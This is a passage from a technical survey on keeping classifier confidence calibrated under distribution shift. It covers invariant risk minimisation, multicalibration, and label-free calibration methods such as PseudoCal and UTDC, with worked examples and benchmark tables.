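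Joint calibration rejects every classifier that uses the colour. The four possible inputs can form 15 groups that might share a score, and Kamath and colleagues calculated the frequency of positives in each. The only invariant classifiers that remain either predict from the shape, with a calibrated confidence of 0.75, or always output 0.5. Both are calibrated, so choosing between them also requires comparing their accuracy. The shape classifier is the more accurate of the two, but it gets only 75% of the pooled training examples right, while predicting from the colour gets 85%.

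### Why the IRMv1 penalty can accept the colour

Arjovsky and co-authors proposed an older approach to the same goal, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), in 2019. IRM looks for features on which the same final predictor is optimal in every domain. With squared loss or log loss, this is equivalent to the invariance that Wald and colleagues define. Finding such features exactly requires solving one optimisation problem inside another, so Arjovsky and co-authors replaced the requirement with a penalty called IRMv1.

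The penalty is positive only when multiplying all of the classifier's outputs by one number slightly above or below 1 would reduce the loss in a domain. With log loss, the outputs are raw scores and the multiplier is the inverse of a temperature, so the penalty is zero if the best temperature in every domain is 1. This condition is weaker than calibration, because a classifier can be overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others and still have a best temperature of 1.

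In the example above, IRMv1 in its strict form, with the penalty held at zero, does find the classifier that uses shape alone. Kamath and colleagues show that it can fail when the stable feature is more reliable. Let the shape be right 90% of the time and the colour 80% and 75%. With squared loss, strict IRMv1 then selects a classifier that always predicts the shape's class but lets the colour influence its confidence:

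| | Reported confidence | Right in domain 1 | Right in domain 2 | Right if the colour is right 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues agree | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.964 | 0.50 |
| Clues disagree | 0.647 | 0.692 | 0.750 | 0.988 |

The classifier is slightly overconfident when the clues agree and clearly underconfident when they disagree. For squared loss, with classes coded as −1 and 1, the penalty is zero if output × (output − label) averages to zero in each domain. In domain 1, the clues agree on 74% of inputs. On these, the output is 0.956 in the direction of the shape's class and the average label is 0.946, which contributes 0.74 × 0.956 × 0.010 = 0.007. On the other 26%, the output is 0.294 and the average label is 0.385, which contributes 0.26 × 0.294 × (−0.091) = −0.007. The two contributions cancel, and the same happens in domain 2.

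In the new domain the classifier is still right 90% of the time, so accuracy would not reveal the failure. But its Brier score is 0.19, while always reporting 0.9 for the shape's class would give 0.09. Ordinary training without a penalty also does better than strict IRMv1 in this domain. Adding training domains doesn't help as long as the colour is right more than 72% of the time in each. The false solution exists only if the stable feature is right more than about 85% of the time, or less than 15%, so it doesn't occur in the example with 75%.

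This classifier also fails joint calibration, because a confidence of 0.647 can't match both 0.692 and 0.750. Wald and colleagues' training penalty, CLOvE, is zero only for a classifier that is calibrated in every training domain, so only the shape classifier and the constant one have zero penalty.

### When two domains are enough

Theorem 1 requires many domains, but two were enough in the shape and colour example because calibration extends to any weighted sum of the training domains that is itself a probability distribution, even if some weights are negative. At each score, the difference between the predicted and actual number of positives is zero in every training domain, so it is also zero in the sum. The domain where the colour is right 10% of the time equals 8 times domain 2 minus 7 times domain 1. For the colour, 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1, and the same weights reproduce the frequency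 of every combination of shape, colour and label. A classifier that is calibrated in the domains where the colour is right 90% and 80% of the time is therefore also calibrated where it is right 10% of the time, even though 10% is far outside the training range.

Kamath and colleagues prove a more general result for problems with finitely many inputs and labels. If the probabilities in all domains follow one analytic function of some parameter, such as a polynomial, then almost any two domains determine which classifiers are invariant in all of them. Gradual change between domains isn't enough. In their counterexample, the shape's accuracy first stays at 90% while the colour's falls from 100% to 70%. The colour's accuracy then stays at 70% while the shape becomes less and less reliable. A developer with labelled data from every domain in the first stretch couldn't tell whether the analytic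 condition holds, and would have no sign that the shape would fail in the second.

A flexible classifier can also pass the test by recognising the domain. If each image carries the name of its hospital, the classifier could report 0.9 for the class indicated by the colour at the first hospital and 0.8 at the second. It would be perfectly calibrated at both, even though it predicts the class from colour alone. Since no score occurs at both hospitals, there are no scores to compare under the definition of invariance. Kamath and colleagues cite related work by Rosenfeld and co-authors, in which a classifier can pass the IRMv1 penalty by memorising training domains that barely overlap.

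Calibration in a new domain also doesn't guarantee that the scores remain useful. Kamath and colleagues construct domains in which two features each support a classifier that is calibrated everywhere, with scores of 0.35, 0.5 or 0.65. If the training domains favour the second feature, IRM selects it, but in other domains that feature takes its neutral value more and more often. In the limit, every case gets a score of 0.5, so the classifier is still calibrated but has zero resolution.

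### Small differences and finite samples

The theorems compare exact frequencies, but a developer can only estimate these from samples. Suppose that, by chance, the shape is right 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the time in three training samples. No single confidence matches all three, so only a constant classifier can still meet the exact requirement. Kamath and colleagues used these numbers to imitate sampling error, and strict IRMv1 returned a constant classifier. With a moderate penalty weight, IRMv1 produced nearly the same classifier from the slightly distorted data as from the exact data. Above a certain weight, it switched abruptly to the constant classifier.

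One therefore has to allow some error, but calibration and invariance are still approximately equivalent when it is small. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* that if a suitably averaged squared calibration error is at most *α* in every domain, replacing the scores cannot reduce the mean squared error in any domain by more than 2√*α*. For *α* = 0.0001, or errors of about one percentage point, this limit is 0.02. They also extend the result to reweightings of a single source.

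However, a classifier can have small calibration errors in every training domain and still give a spurious feature a large weight. Suppose a third hospital joins A and C, and the spurious feature there has a mean of 0.75 and a variance of 0.76. The three hospitals are in general position, so Theorem 1 applies (three domains, one spurious feature), and a classifier calibrated at all three must ignore the spurious feature. But a classifier that weights both features equally is nearly calibrated at all three. At raw score 1, the share of ill patients is 0.881 at A and C and 0.880 at the new hospital. Even with 10,000 patients at that score, the standard error would be about 0.003, so no realistic sample would reveal the miscalibration.

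Wald and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only linear models with unlimited data, and present them as motivation for the method rather than a full justification. Most of the evidence for using the method with neural networks therefore has to come from their results on real data.

### Classifiers that fit their training data perfectly

Large networks often classify every training example correctly with confidence close to 1, which makes them almost perfectly calibrated on the training examples from every domain, whichever features they use. The IRMv1 penalty has the same weakness. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) prove in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* that if the training losses of all domains add up to at most *δ*, the penalty in each domain is at most 2*Lδ*, where *L* limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. This is because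 a loss that can't fall below zero has little slope when it is close to zero. If *L* is 1 and the total loss is 0.001, the penalty can't exceed 0.002, even for a network that relies on spurious features. This failure is most likely when the training domains are similar and the network is large.

Measuring the penalty differently would not be enough. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some settings no learning rule that fits the training data perfectly can find a stable classifier. The proof covers linear classifiers with more features than training examples, and whether it extends to neural networks is open. It assumes two training domains in which the classes are equally common. Each example is the sum of a stable signal, a spurious signal and random noise. In each domain, a number *θ* between −1 and 1 sets the strength and direction of the spurious signal.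 To be calibrated in both domains, a classifier must give the spurious signal no weight, and several other definitions of invariance require the same.

Suppose a classifier responds to the two signals with strengths *a* and *b*. Its error rate depends on *a* + *θb*, which measures how far apart it keeps the classes. If *b* ≥ *a* > 0, there is a domain where this sum is zero and the classifier does no better than chance. The theorem states that, for some choice of signal strengths and number of features, any learning rule that separates the training data with a given margin has at least a 99% probability of producing a classifier whose worst-case error is at least one half. The margin is the distance from the class boundary to the nearest training example, and it can be arbitrarily small. The theorem does not cover some combinations in which the second domain reverses the spurious signal.

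This happens because such a classifier has so many features that it can classify each example correctly by responding to that example's random noise. Its weights are then in effect a weighted sum of the training examples, and every example from the first domain adds some of the spurious signal. Separating the data requires a minimum total weight on these examples. If the spurious signal is strong enough relative to the stable one, even that minimum makes *b* larger than *a*. A classifier that uses only the stable signal would also fit the data perfectly, but no learning rule can reliably pick it out from the many others that do.

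The remedy is to impose invariance on data that the classifier hasn't already fitted:

1. Split the labelled data from each domain in half.
2. On the first halves, fit a separate classifier for each domain. These may fit their data perfectly.
3. On the second halves, combine the two classifiers using one weight for each. Choose the weights that best predict the labels, subject to the invariance requirement.

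The last step can't fit the noise because it adjusts only two numbers. Suppose *θ* is 1 in the first domain and 0.5 in the second. Apart from noise, the first classifier responds to the stable signal plus the spurious one, and the second responds to the stable signal plus half the spurious one. Weights of −0.5 and 1 cancel the spurious signal and leave half the stable one. In the same settings where perfect fitting fails, this procedure reaches any desired worst-case error with at least 99% probability. The proof uses a different form of invariance from calibration, which requires positive cases to have the same average score in both domains, but the procedure can also use other requirements.

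Simulations with 800 examples from one domain and 100 from the other agreed with the theory. With few features, IRMv1 and four other methods had better worst-case accuracy than ordinary training. As the number of features grew, all five fitted the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, while the two-stage procedure remained robust. A second experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background is a misleading clue. The aim was to make the classifier miss positive cases equally often on land and water backgrounds. A penalty for the difference stopped working once the classifier had about 1,000 features and fitted its data perfectly. In the two-stage procedure, the same penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

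## Calibration over many subgroups as protection against unknown shifts

A developer with data from only one hospital can still compare groups of patients within it. A classifier is multicalibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies in every group of a chosen family. The groups may overlap, as women, patients over 70 and patients examined on old scanners do. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed multicalibration as a protection against discrimination, because a classifier that is calibrated overall can still understate the risk of one group. Multicalibration also helps under shift if the shift only changes how common the groups are.

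For two classes, let *f(X)* be the probability of the positive class, *Y* the label (1 or 0), and *h(X)* a function that is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. Multicalibration requires, for every *h* in the family and every score *s*,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(X)\,(Y-s)\,\big|\,f(X)=s\bigr]=0$$

Later versions allow *h* to take other values too, so that it acts as a weight on each input.

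### Finding and correcting group errors

The usual way to achieve this is boosting, which improves a model by adding many simple corrections. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, give a general procedure that covers most earlier versions. In a common form it works as follows:

1. Take any trained classifier and sort labelled examples into bins by score.
2. In each bin, fit a simple model, the auditor, that predicts the remaining error (label minus score) from the inputs.
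3. On held-out labelled examples, find the bin where the auditor's predictions match the actual errors most strongly.
4. If the match exceeds a set tolerance, shift the scores in that bin by part or all of the predicted error and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

In the scanner example, let the label be whether the prediction is correct. An auditor with access to the scanner type detects that the confidence of 0.8 is 0.15 too low for new scanners and 0.15 too high for old ones. Full corrections give scores of 0.95 for new scanners and 0.65 for old ones, which stay calibrated at a hospital with any mix of the two.

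The corrections also reduce the mean squared error, here from 0.16 to 0.1375. The difference of 0.0225 is the grouping loss calculated earlier. In general, correcting an average error of *δ* in a group that makes up a share *p* of the data lowers the mean squared error by *pδ*². The mean squared error can't fall below zero, so the procedure can make only a limited number of large corrections.

### Universal adaptability

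Under covariate shift, reweighting the source by the density ratio *w(x)* from importance weighting gives the calibration gap on the target:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[Y-s\mid f(X)=s]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)(Y-s)\mid f(X)=s]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[w(X)\mid f(X)=s]}$$

If *w* belongs to the family, multicalibration makes the numerator zero, so the classifier is calibrated on the target too. This doesn't require knowing *w* or seeing the target in advance. A small family can cover many shifts, because a numerator that is zero for several groups is also zero for any weighted sum of them. The weights of 0.2 for new scanners and 1.8 for old ones are such a sum, as are the weights for any other mix of new and old scanners.

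Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022) proved a related result in *Universal adaptability*. They estimated how common an outcome is in a target population by averaging a model's predictions over unlabelled target inputs. If the model is multicalibrated on the source, this estimate is nearly as good as one from importance weighting fitted to that target. The extra error is at most the multicalibration error plus a term for how badly the chosen family of weights fits the true ones. The theorem needs only multiaccuracy, a weaker property that requires each group's predictions to be right on average but not at each score.

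They tested the method on 15-year mortality in two US health surveys. In the source survey, 27.7% of adults died within that time, compared with 17.6% in the target. They trained a random forest on the source and corrected it by boosting, with ridge regression (a regularised linear model) as the auditor. The table gives the absolute error of the estimated mortality rate in percentage points. The weighting column uses separate weights for each subgroup, except in the first row.

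| Target population | True rate (%) | Importance weighting | Random forest | Forest after boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 17.6 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Women | 16.5 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Aged 18–24 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 86.3 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Hispanic | 10.2 | 0.5 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Boosting improved the forest's estimate for 11 of the 12 subgroups in the study, all but the oldest. The boosted forest also beat the subgroup-specific weights on seven of the 12, although it was fitted without the unlabelled target data that those weights used. These comparisons cover only the error in each subgroup's average prediction, and a model can get a group's average right while being miscalibrated at most scores.

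In a second experiment, the errors depended heavily on the family. Kim and colleagues used survey data on voting in the 2014 US midterm election to construct targets that differed more and more from the source. Errors stayed low with ridge regression as the auditor. With a decision tree as the auditor, they stayed low when a tree had also generated the shift, but became considerable when a logistic model had generated it.

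### When the family misses the shift

Theorem 9 of Ye and Li shows what happens when the family only approximates the density ratio. Suppose a predictor has a multicalibration error of at most *α* on the source, for every product of a weight in the family and a group of interest. Its error on the same groups in the target is then at most

$$\alpha+C^2\,\min_{\tilde w}\lVert w-\tilde w\rVert$$

where *w̃* ranges over the weights in the family, the distance is the root mean squared difference over source inputs, and *C* limits the size of the functions involved (1 for groups and probabilities). Using score bins as the groups turns this into a statement about calibration.

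In the scanner example, a family that includes both scanner types contains *w* exactly, so only *α* remains in the bound. Ordinary calibration corresponds to a family containing only equal weights, which are at a distance of 0.8 from *w*. The bound then allows an error of 0.8, although the actual error was 0.12. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying safe shifts than for predicting how much error other shifts cause.

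Boosting can also protect against more shifts than its auditor can represent in one step, because the corrections add up. Sums of small decision trees can approximate very complicated functions, while sums of corrections to a fixed set of groups remain limited to those groups. In Ye and Li's simulations, which predicted a number rather than a class, tree auditors reduced errors under nonlinear shifts much more than linear or constant auditors did. Ye and Li suggest trees as a safer default when little is known about the shift. In the voting experiment, however, the linear auditor did better on logistic shifts.

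An auditor can't correct for a feature it doesn't have. When Ye and Li removed the variables that defined the groups and didn't split the data by group, boosting barely reduced group errors, whichever auditor they used. A hospital would have the same problem if it didn't record the scanner type and couldn't infer it from the image.

### Groups that depend on the label

Weights on the inputs alone can't represent concept shift, so Wu and colleagues let *h* depend on the label as well. Weighting the source distribution by the ratio *p<sub>t</sub>(x, y)*/*p<sub>s</sub>(x, y)* gives the target distribution under any shift, as long as the source contains every combination of input and label that occurs in the target. If the family contains this ratio, a multicalibrated classifier is calibrated on the target even when *p(y|x)* has changed.

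With several training domains, the family can consist of the density ratio of each domain to the pooled data. Multicalibration then means calibration in every domain, so a small multicalibration error implies approximate invariance, as described earlier. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse. If replacing the scores can improve predictions only slightly in any domain, the multicalibration error is small. This guarantee weakens when one domain supplies very little of the data.

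But a larger family isn't always better. When groups depend only on inputs, the true probabilities always satisfy every condition. That changes once they depend on labels. Suppose the family contains *h(x, y)* = *y*, which corresponds to a target with only positive cases. For a two-class problem, the condition at score *s* becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(Y-s)\mid f(X)=s]=(1-s)\,P(Y=1\mid f(X)=s)=0$$

Either the score is 1 or no input with that score is positive. A classifier that is also calibrated on the source must then score every input 0 or 1 and always be right, which is impossible when the inputs don't determine the label.

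This also rules out protection against an unknown label shift. Label-shift weights have the form *a* + *by*, so adding even one to the family of a calibrated classifier leads to the same impossible condition. The classifier needs some information about the new prevalence.

Wu and colleagues show that, for any given predictor, the largest possible family consists of all weighted sums of the density ratios to distributions where the predictor is invariant. A predictor that uses more features can be more accurate but generally tolerates fewer shifts. In the example with coloured digits, a classifier stays calibrated however the colours change if it uses only shape, but not if it also uses colour.

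### MC-Pseudolabel

Wu and colleagues' algorithm, MC-Pseudolabel, starts with an ordinarily trained model and repeats three steps:

1. Sort the training examples into levels by the model's current prediction.
2. At each level, fit a linear regression that predicts the outcome from the group functions.
3. Treat the fitted values as new labels, called pseudolabels, and train the model to predict them from the inputs alone.

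The third step is needed because the group functions use the true outcome, which is missing for new cases. This step can increase the error on the source data, so the usual proof that boosting converges no longer applies. Wu and colleagues prove convergence for normally distributed data, where the algorithm can recover the best predictor based on the stable features alone. For other data, they show that the result is multicalibrated if the pseudolabels end up hardly more accurate than the model.

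If the domains are known, the group functions come from a classifier that estimates an example's domain from its input and outcome. Otherwise, the method gives more weight to examples that an ordinary model predicts badly, on the assumption that many of them belong to a hidden minority group.

The tests covered personal income in occupations not used for training, poverty in new countries estimated from satellite images, and a ship's power consumption under different conditions. The first three rows of the table give results with settings chosen using only source data.

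| Method | Income, error | Poverty, correlation | Ship power, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.487 | 0.48 | 1.92 |
| Best other robust method | 0.455 | 0.47 | 1.69 |
| MC-Pseudolabel | 0.428 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| Trained on target data | 0.332 | 0.71 | 1.18 |

Errors are root mean squared errors, and the correlation is the lower of the values for urban and rural areas. The income result is the clearest, since on poverty and ship power the advantage over the next-best method was smaller than the reported uncertainty. All three tasks are regression, and none of these scores measures calibration. A correlation, for example, wouldn't change if every prediction doubled. The experiments therefore support the claim that MC-Pseudolabel improves predictions under shift, but they don't show whether it keeps a classifier's confidence accurate.

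### How much data it takes

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, multicalibration needs on the order of 1/*ε*³ labelled examples to keep the error within *ε*, compared with 1/*ε*² for ordinary calibration. For an error of 0.05, that is 8,000 examples instead of 400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The original 2017 algorithm is guaranteed to work with on the order of 1/*ε*⁷ examples, or 1.28 billion for the same error. The best known methods reach the 1/*ε*³ rate with predictors that partly randomise their scores, which a hospital may not want.

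In the best known bound, the data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles it. Small groups are a bigger problem than numerous ones, because the error weights each group by its size. If the tolerance is 0.005 over the whole source, a group that makes up 1% of the data can still be off by 0.5 on average, and a target consisting only of that group would then have an error of 0.5.

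More classes also make the task harder. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) note in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* that the number of examples needed usually grows exponentially with the number of classes. They tested only two-class problems.

### Whether neural networks need the correction

A large network may already be close to multicalibrated. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) bases its proof on the fact that correcting a calibration error within a group lowers the loss. A slightly larger network could include that correction, so if extra size would hardly lower the loss, no large group errors can remain. Hansen and colleagues point out that the proof assumes an idealised training procedure.

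One empirical study tested two families of multicalibration algorithms in more than 45,000 runs. Each dataset had 10 to 20 defined groups, each with at least 0.5% of the data, and the study measured the largest calibration error in any group. This is also the calibration error on a target that consists entirely of that group, so the results are relevant to changes in the mix of known groups, but not to new kinds of input.

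On tables of personal, financial and medical data, correction generally did not improve simple neural networks significantly. On medical expenditure data, for example, their worst-group error was 0.086 without correction, 0.076 with one algorithm and 0.104 with the other, and the improvement was within the variation between runs. Mortgage data were an exception, with improvements of 0.03 to 0.07.

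Larger networks for images and text benefited more often. The original algorithm reduced the worst-group error in five of six cases, most strongly for a vision transformer on tissue images, from 0.07 to 0.02. Isotonic regression, which uses no group information, helped in four of the six. On toxic online comments, it reduced a language model's error from 0.060 to 0.032, while both multicalibration algorithms reduced it only to 0.043. On product reviews, the original algorithm reduced the error from 0.094 to 0.047, while isotonic regression reduced it only to 0.078.

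The algorithms were also hard to use. Many settings brought no improvement, and the best ones differed between datasets. Reusing the training data for the correction sometimes raised the worst-group error by 0.05 to 0.1, but holding out separate data left less for training the classifier. Hansen and colleagues therefore recommend trying isotonic regression or another ordinary calibrator first.

Results from Meta are more favourable. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) uses boosted decision trees as the auditor and gives them the model's current prediction as an extra feature. The trees find the miscalibrated groups, so the user specifies only which features to consider. To prevent overfitting, the method stops as soon as the loss on held-out data rises, and it returns the original model if the first round doesn't help. In live comparisons, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling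 for 24 of 27 models. Among more than 120 other production models, it improved ECE for 86% and log loss for 89%.

These figures come from Meta's own applications and don't separate out cases where the data had shifted. They also conflict less with Hansen and colleagues' results than they might seem to, because the gains there were largest on the datasets with the most examples, and a web company has far more labelled data than most hospitals.

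## Experiments that use unlabelled target data

In most experiments in this area, researchers adapt a network using labelled source images and unlabelled target images, then use the target images again to correct its confidence without labels. Only afterwards do they use the withheld target labels to compute the ECE. For comparison, they also fit an "oracle" temperature to those labels, which indicates roughly how well a single temperature could do. The usual test sets are Office-Home, VisDA and DomainNet. DomainNet contains about 600,000 images in styles such as photographs, clip art, paintings and sketches.

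Such an experiment shows whether unlabelled images from a target are enough to correct confidence on that target. It can't show how well a method works under an unseen shift, because the method has already processed the images it is scored on. The target is also conveniently large and uniform, with hundreds or thousands of images in one style available at once. In every study below, the people who proposed a method also ran the methods it was compared with.

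*A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs* (Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné, 2019) was an early attempt to fit a temperature to unlabelled target images. It counted each image towards several classes, with weights chosen so that the totals matched the known class proportions. This requires those proportions to be the same in source and target. Later methods drop that requirement but make other assumptions.

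### PseudoCal: learning from blended images

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Pseudo-Calibration*, create labelled examples out of the unlabelled target images. Their method, PseudoCal, needs no source data:

1. Let the adapted network predict a class for every target image.
2. Pair images with different predicted classes and blend their pixels, taking 65% from one image and 35% from the other.
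3. Label each blend with the class predicted for its dominant image.
4. Run the network on the blends and fit a temperature to these labels in the usual way.

The blending is essential. When a temperature is fitted by log loss, correct predictions pull it down and wrong ones push it up. If the network's predictions on the original images served as labels, every prediction would count as correct, and the temperature would fall towards zero. Confidence would then be 100% everywhere, and the ECE would equal the error rate. This happened to a network adapted from photographs to clip art with CDAN. The network classified 53.0% of the target images correctly, and fitting the temperature to its own predictions raised its ECE from 9.8% to 47.0%. Fitting the temperature to blended images instead lowered the ECE to 1.5%, close to the oracle's 1.3%.

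Errors on blends may resemble real errors if images of the same class form clusters and the network makes most of its mistakes near the boundaries between them. Adding part of an image from another class moves the dominant image towards a boundary. If the prediction stays the same, the image was probably well inside its cluster and the prediction is likely to be correct. If the prediction changes, the image was probably near a boundary, where mistakes are common.

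For individual images, this correspondence is weak. In the clip-art example, the prediction stayed the same after blending for 52% of the images that the network had classified correctly and 28% of those it had got wrong. Its accuracy on the blends was therefore about 41%, well below its true accuracy of 53%. Hu and colleagues score the match between real and blended errors at about 60% across their networks, but the score could reach 50% even if the two were unrelated. The fitted temperature can still be good because blending presumably lowers the network's confidence along with its accuracy.

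The method worked best when the dominant image made up 60% to 80% of the blend. At 51%, the network got most blends wrong, the temperature came out too high and ECE in the clip-art example rose to 15.2%. A user without target labels couldn't tune this share, so it helps that Hu and colleagues were able to use 65% for all their tasks.

PseudoCal also fails if the network has not yet learned the clusters. Hu and colleagues applied it at different points during training on an Office-Home task. When accuracy was 11%, it raised ECE from 7.7% to 34.9%. It lowered ECE from 11.7% to 6.0% when accuracy was 37%, and from 22.3% to 3.7% when accuracy was 49%.

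A more accurate network can still have the same problem on part of its data. Suppose it assigns a whole cluster of images to the wrong class. Those images lie far from any decision boundary, so blending doesn't change their predictions, which are then counted as correct. The mistake can't be detected from the unlabelled images alone.

On the standard benchmarks, however, the assumption held well enough. Averaged over six adaptation methods, ECE with PseudoCal was 5.2% on Office-Home, 4.5% on VisDA and 2.8% on DomainNet. With the next-best label-free method on each, it was 9.5%, 7.2% and 8.8%. PseudoCal also helped when some source classes were missing from the target, which changes the class proportions, reducing ECE on Office-Home from 14.8% to 6.2%, compared with 10.5% for an ensemble. When little correction was needed, it sometimes made calibration worse. For one adaptation method on Office-31,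 a smaller collection of office objects, ECE on one of the three domains rose from 4.6% to 6.6%.

### UTDC: estimating the target accuracy

The method of Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, uses labelled source images as well. UTDC first estimates the network's overall accuracy on the target, then spreads that estimate over different levels of confidence:

1. Estimate the target accuracy from the unlabelled images.
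2. Sort the source images by confidence into equally filled bins and measure the accuracy in each.
3. Multiply every bin's accuracy by the ratio of estimated target accuracy to source accuracy.
4. Sort the target images into the same number of bins, and choose the temperature that brings average confidence in each bin closest to the rescaled accuracy.

Suppose the source accuracy is 90%, with 98%, 92% and 80% in three bins, and the estimated target accuracy is 60%. The ratio of target to source accuracy is 2/3, so the method multiplies each bin's accuracy by 2/3 to get the desired confidence in the three target bins, about 65%, 61% and 53%. This assumes that accuracy falls by the same proportion in every bin. If the network were still right on 95% of its most confident target predictions and much worse on the rest, these values would be wrong even with a perfect estimate of overall accuracy.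 Penso supports the assumption with a plot of one Office-Home task, in which the ratio was similar across bins.

For the first step, Penso mostly uses a technique that makes 50 altered copies of the source images by cropping, blurring and similar changes. It measures the network's accuracy on each copy and the copy's distance from the original images, fits a straight line to these pairs, and uses the line to estimate accuracy at the target's distance. The estimates were off by an average of 3.3 percentage points on Office-Home and 5.0 on VisDA, compared with 5.1 and 3.5 for the threshold technique of Garg and colleagues. Errors were larger in Bahi's results on real graphs.

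UTDC had an average calibration error of 8.7% across three adaptation methods on Office-Home. The error fell to 6.2% when UTDC used the true target accuracy, and the oracle temperature gave 3.5%. Better accuracy estimates could therefore close only about half the gap to the oracle.

### The same benchmarks in two papers

Hu et al. and Penso used the same three image collections to test networks adapted with CDAN or a close variant. The table gives average calibration error in percent.

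| Calibration | Office-Home, Hu | Office-Home, Penso | VisDA, Hu | VisDA, Penso | DomainNet, Hu | DomainNet, Penso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 31.3 | 15.9 | 29.9 | 10.0 | 17.9 |
| Temperature fitted on source | 7.9 | 16.7 | 14.2 | 23.4 | 7.8 | 12.4 |
| Weighting (Park and colleagues) | 19.3 | 24.4 | 15.5 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 13.3 |
| Weighting (TransCal) | 11.3 | 22.1 | 4.1 | 36.7 | 20.6 | 23.9 |
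| PseudoCal | 4.0 | – | 3.0 | – | 2.0 | – |
| UTDC | – | 7.9 | – | 3.9 | – | 6.6 |
| Temperature fitted on target labels | 2.7 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The two papers' values are not directly comparable because Penso's networks were far more miscalibrated to begin with, the tasks only partly overlap, and Penso uses a version of ECE with bins that hold equal numbers of samples. The difference in ECE hardly matters on Office-Home, where Penso also reports the ordinary version.

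TransCal's rank among the methods varies between papers, although rankings should be more stable. On VisDA, it came close to PseudoCal in Hu and colleagues' experiment but was worse than no calibration in Penso's, even though Penso used the original TransCal code. Both papers found it worse than no calibration on DomainNet, and worse than a temperature fitted on source data on Office-Home, where Wang and colleagues, who proposed TransCal, had found it clearly better than that temperature. The benefit of weighting evidently depends on details of the network and its training, and a user without target labels would have no way to check whether it helps.

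To help explain why weighting fails, Penso sorted the source images in one Office-Home task into fifths by how much they resembled the target. Accuracy was about the same in every fifth and higher than on the target. Reweighting the fifths therefore can't lower the estimated accuracy enough, so the temperature stays too low. Over nine Office-Home tasks, TransCal chose an average temperature of 1.57, compared with 2.50 for UTDC and 2.86 for the oracle. Adaptation may be partly responsible for the failure, since it makes source and target features harder to tell apart.

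PseudoCal and UTDC each won in their own author's experiments, and neither study included the other, so the results don't show which is better.

### Training for preserved calibration

Dong and colleagues change the network itself instead of fitting a temperature afterwards. Their condition for preserved calibration says that source and target inputs with the same score must have the same average true probability. The expectation consistency loss measures how far a network is from meeting it:

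1. An extra output layer, trained on source labels, estimates each input's true probabilities. For confidence alone, it estimates the probability that the prediction is correct.
2. The method groups source and target inputs by the network's score and averages the estimates in each group, separately for the two domains.
3. The loss is the difference between the two averages, weighted by how many target inputs fall in each group.
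4. The network trains on this loss together with the ordinary classification loss.

Networks train on small batches, so the group averages are noisy. If 100 images are spread over ten groups, each average comes from about ten images, and the two averages will differ by chance even if the condition holds exactly. The loss counts the size of the difference but ignores its sign, so these chance differences don't cancel across batches. Dong and colleagues therefore keep a running average for each group and pull the estimates in each new batch towards it.

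In their experiments, one domain is the target and the others together form the source. The table shows ECE in percent for four of the tasks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and PACS contains images of objects in four styles. The last column gives results for a shift from ImageNet photographs to sketches.

| Calibration | MNIST, LeNet-5 | SVHN, LeNet-5 | PACS art, ResNet-50 | ImageNet sketches, ViT-L |
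|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 61.9 | 33.1 | 55.8 |
| Temperature fitted on source | 27.7 | 61.3 | 31.9 | 53.7 |
| TransCal | 26.9 | 63.7 | 17.1 | 32.7 |
| Distributionally robust learning | 22.3 | 23.7 | 17.1 | 27.1 |
| PseudoCal | 9.1 | 52.4 | 7.9 | 15.7 |
| Expectation consistency loss | 8.5 | 21.5 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Calibrated with target labels | 0.3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

These results are useful evidence for PseudoCal because Dong and colleagues had no stake in its success. PseudoCal was second only to their own method on most tasks, and the difference was often no larger than the variation between runs. On MNIST, for example, the standard deviations were 0.7 and 0.8 points. PseudoCal was slightly better than their method for one network tested on the USPS digits.

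The exception is SVHN, where PseudoCal left an ECE between 48% and 65% for the three networks tested, against 22% to 38% for the new loss. PseudoCal probably did badly because the networks were too inaccurate for its cluster assumption to hold. One had an uncalibrated ECE of 80.8%, so if it was overconfident at every confidence level, it was right on at most 19% of the images. Hu and colleagues had already found that PseudoCal fails at accuracies below about 15%. The new loss also did much worse than calibration with target labels, which left an error of about 1% or less.

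Unlike temperature scaling, training with the loss can change which class the network predicts. Accuracy changed by −1.5 to +2.1 percentage points on the tasks where Dong and colleagues trained for accurate confidence.

### A temperature for every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel in an image. A single temperature is a crude correction because a network may be reliable in the middle of a road and unreliable along its edge. *DA-Cal* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adds a small network that takes the image and the raw scores as input and outputs a separate temperature for each pixel.

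DA-Cal works with self-training, in which a slowly changing copy of the network (the teacher) predicts classes for the target images and the network then learns from those predictions. A hard label gives only the predicted class, while a soft label keeps all the probabilities. Each training step has three parts:

1. Update a temporary copy of the network using soft labels that the temperature network has adjusted.
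2. Test this copy on images pasted together from source and target, with true labels for the source parts and hard labels for the rest. Adjust the temperature network to make the copy do better.
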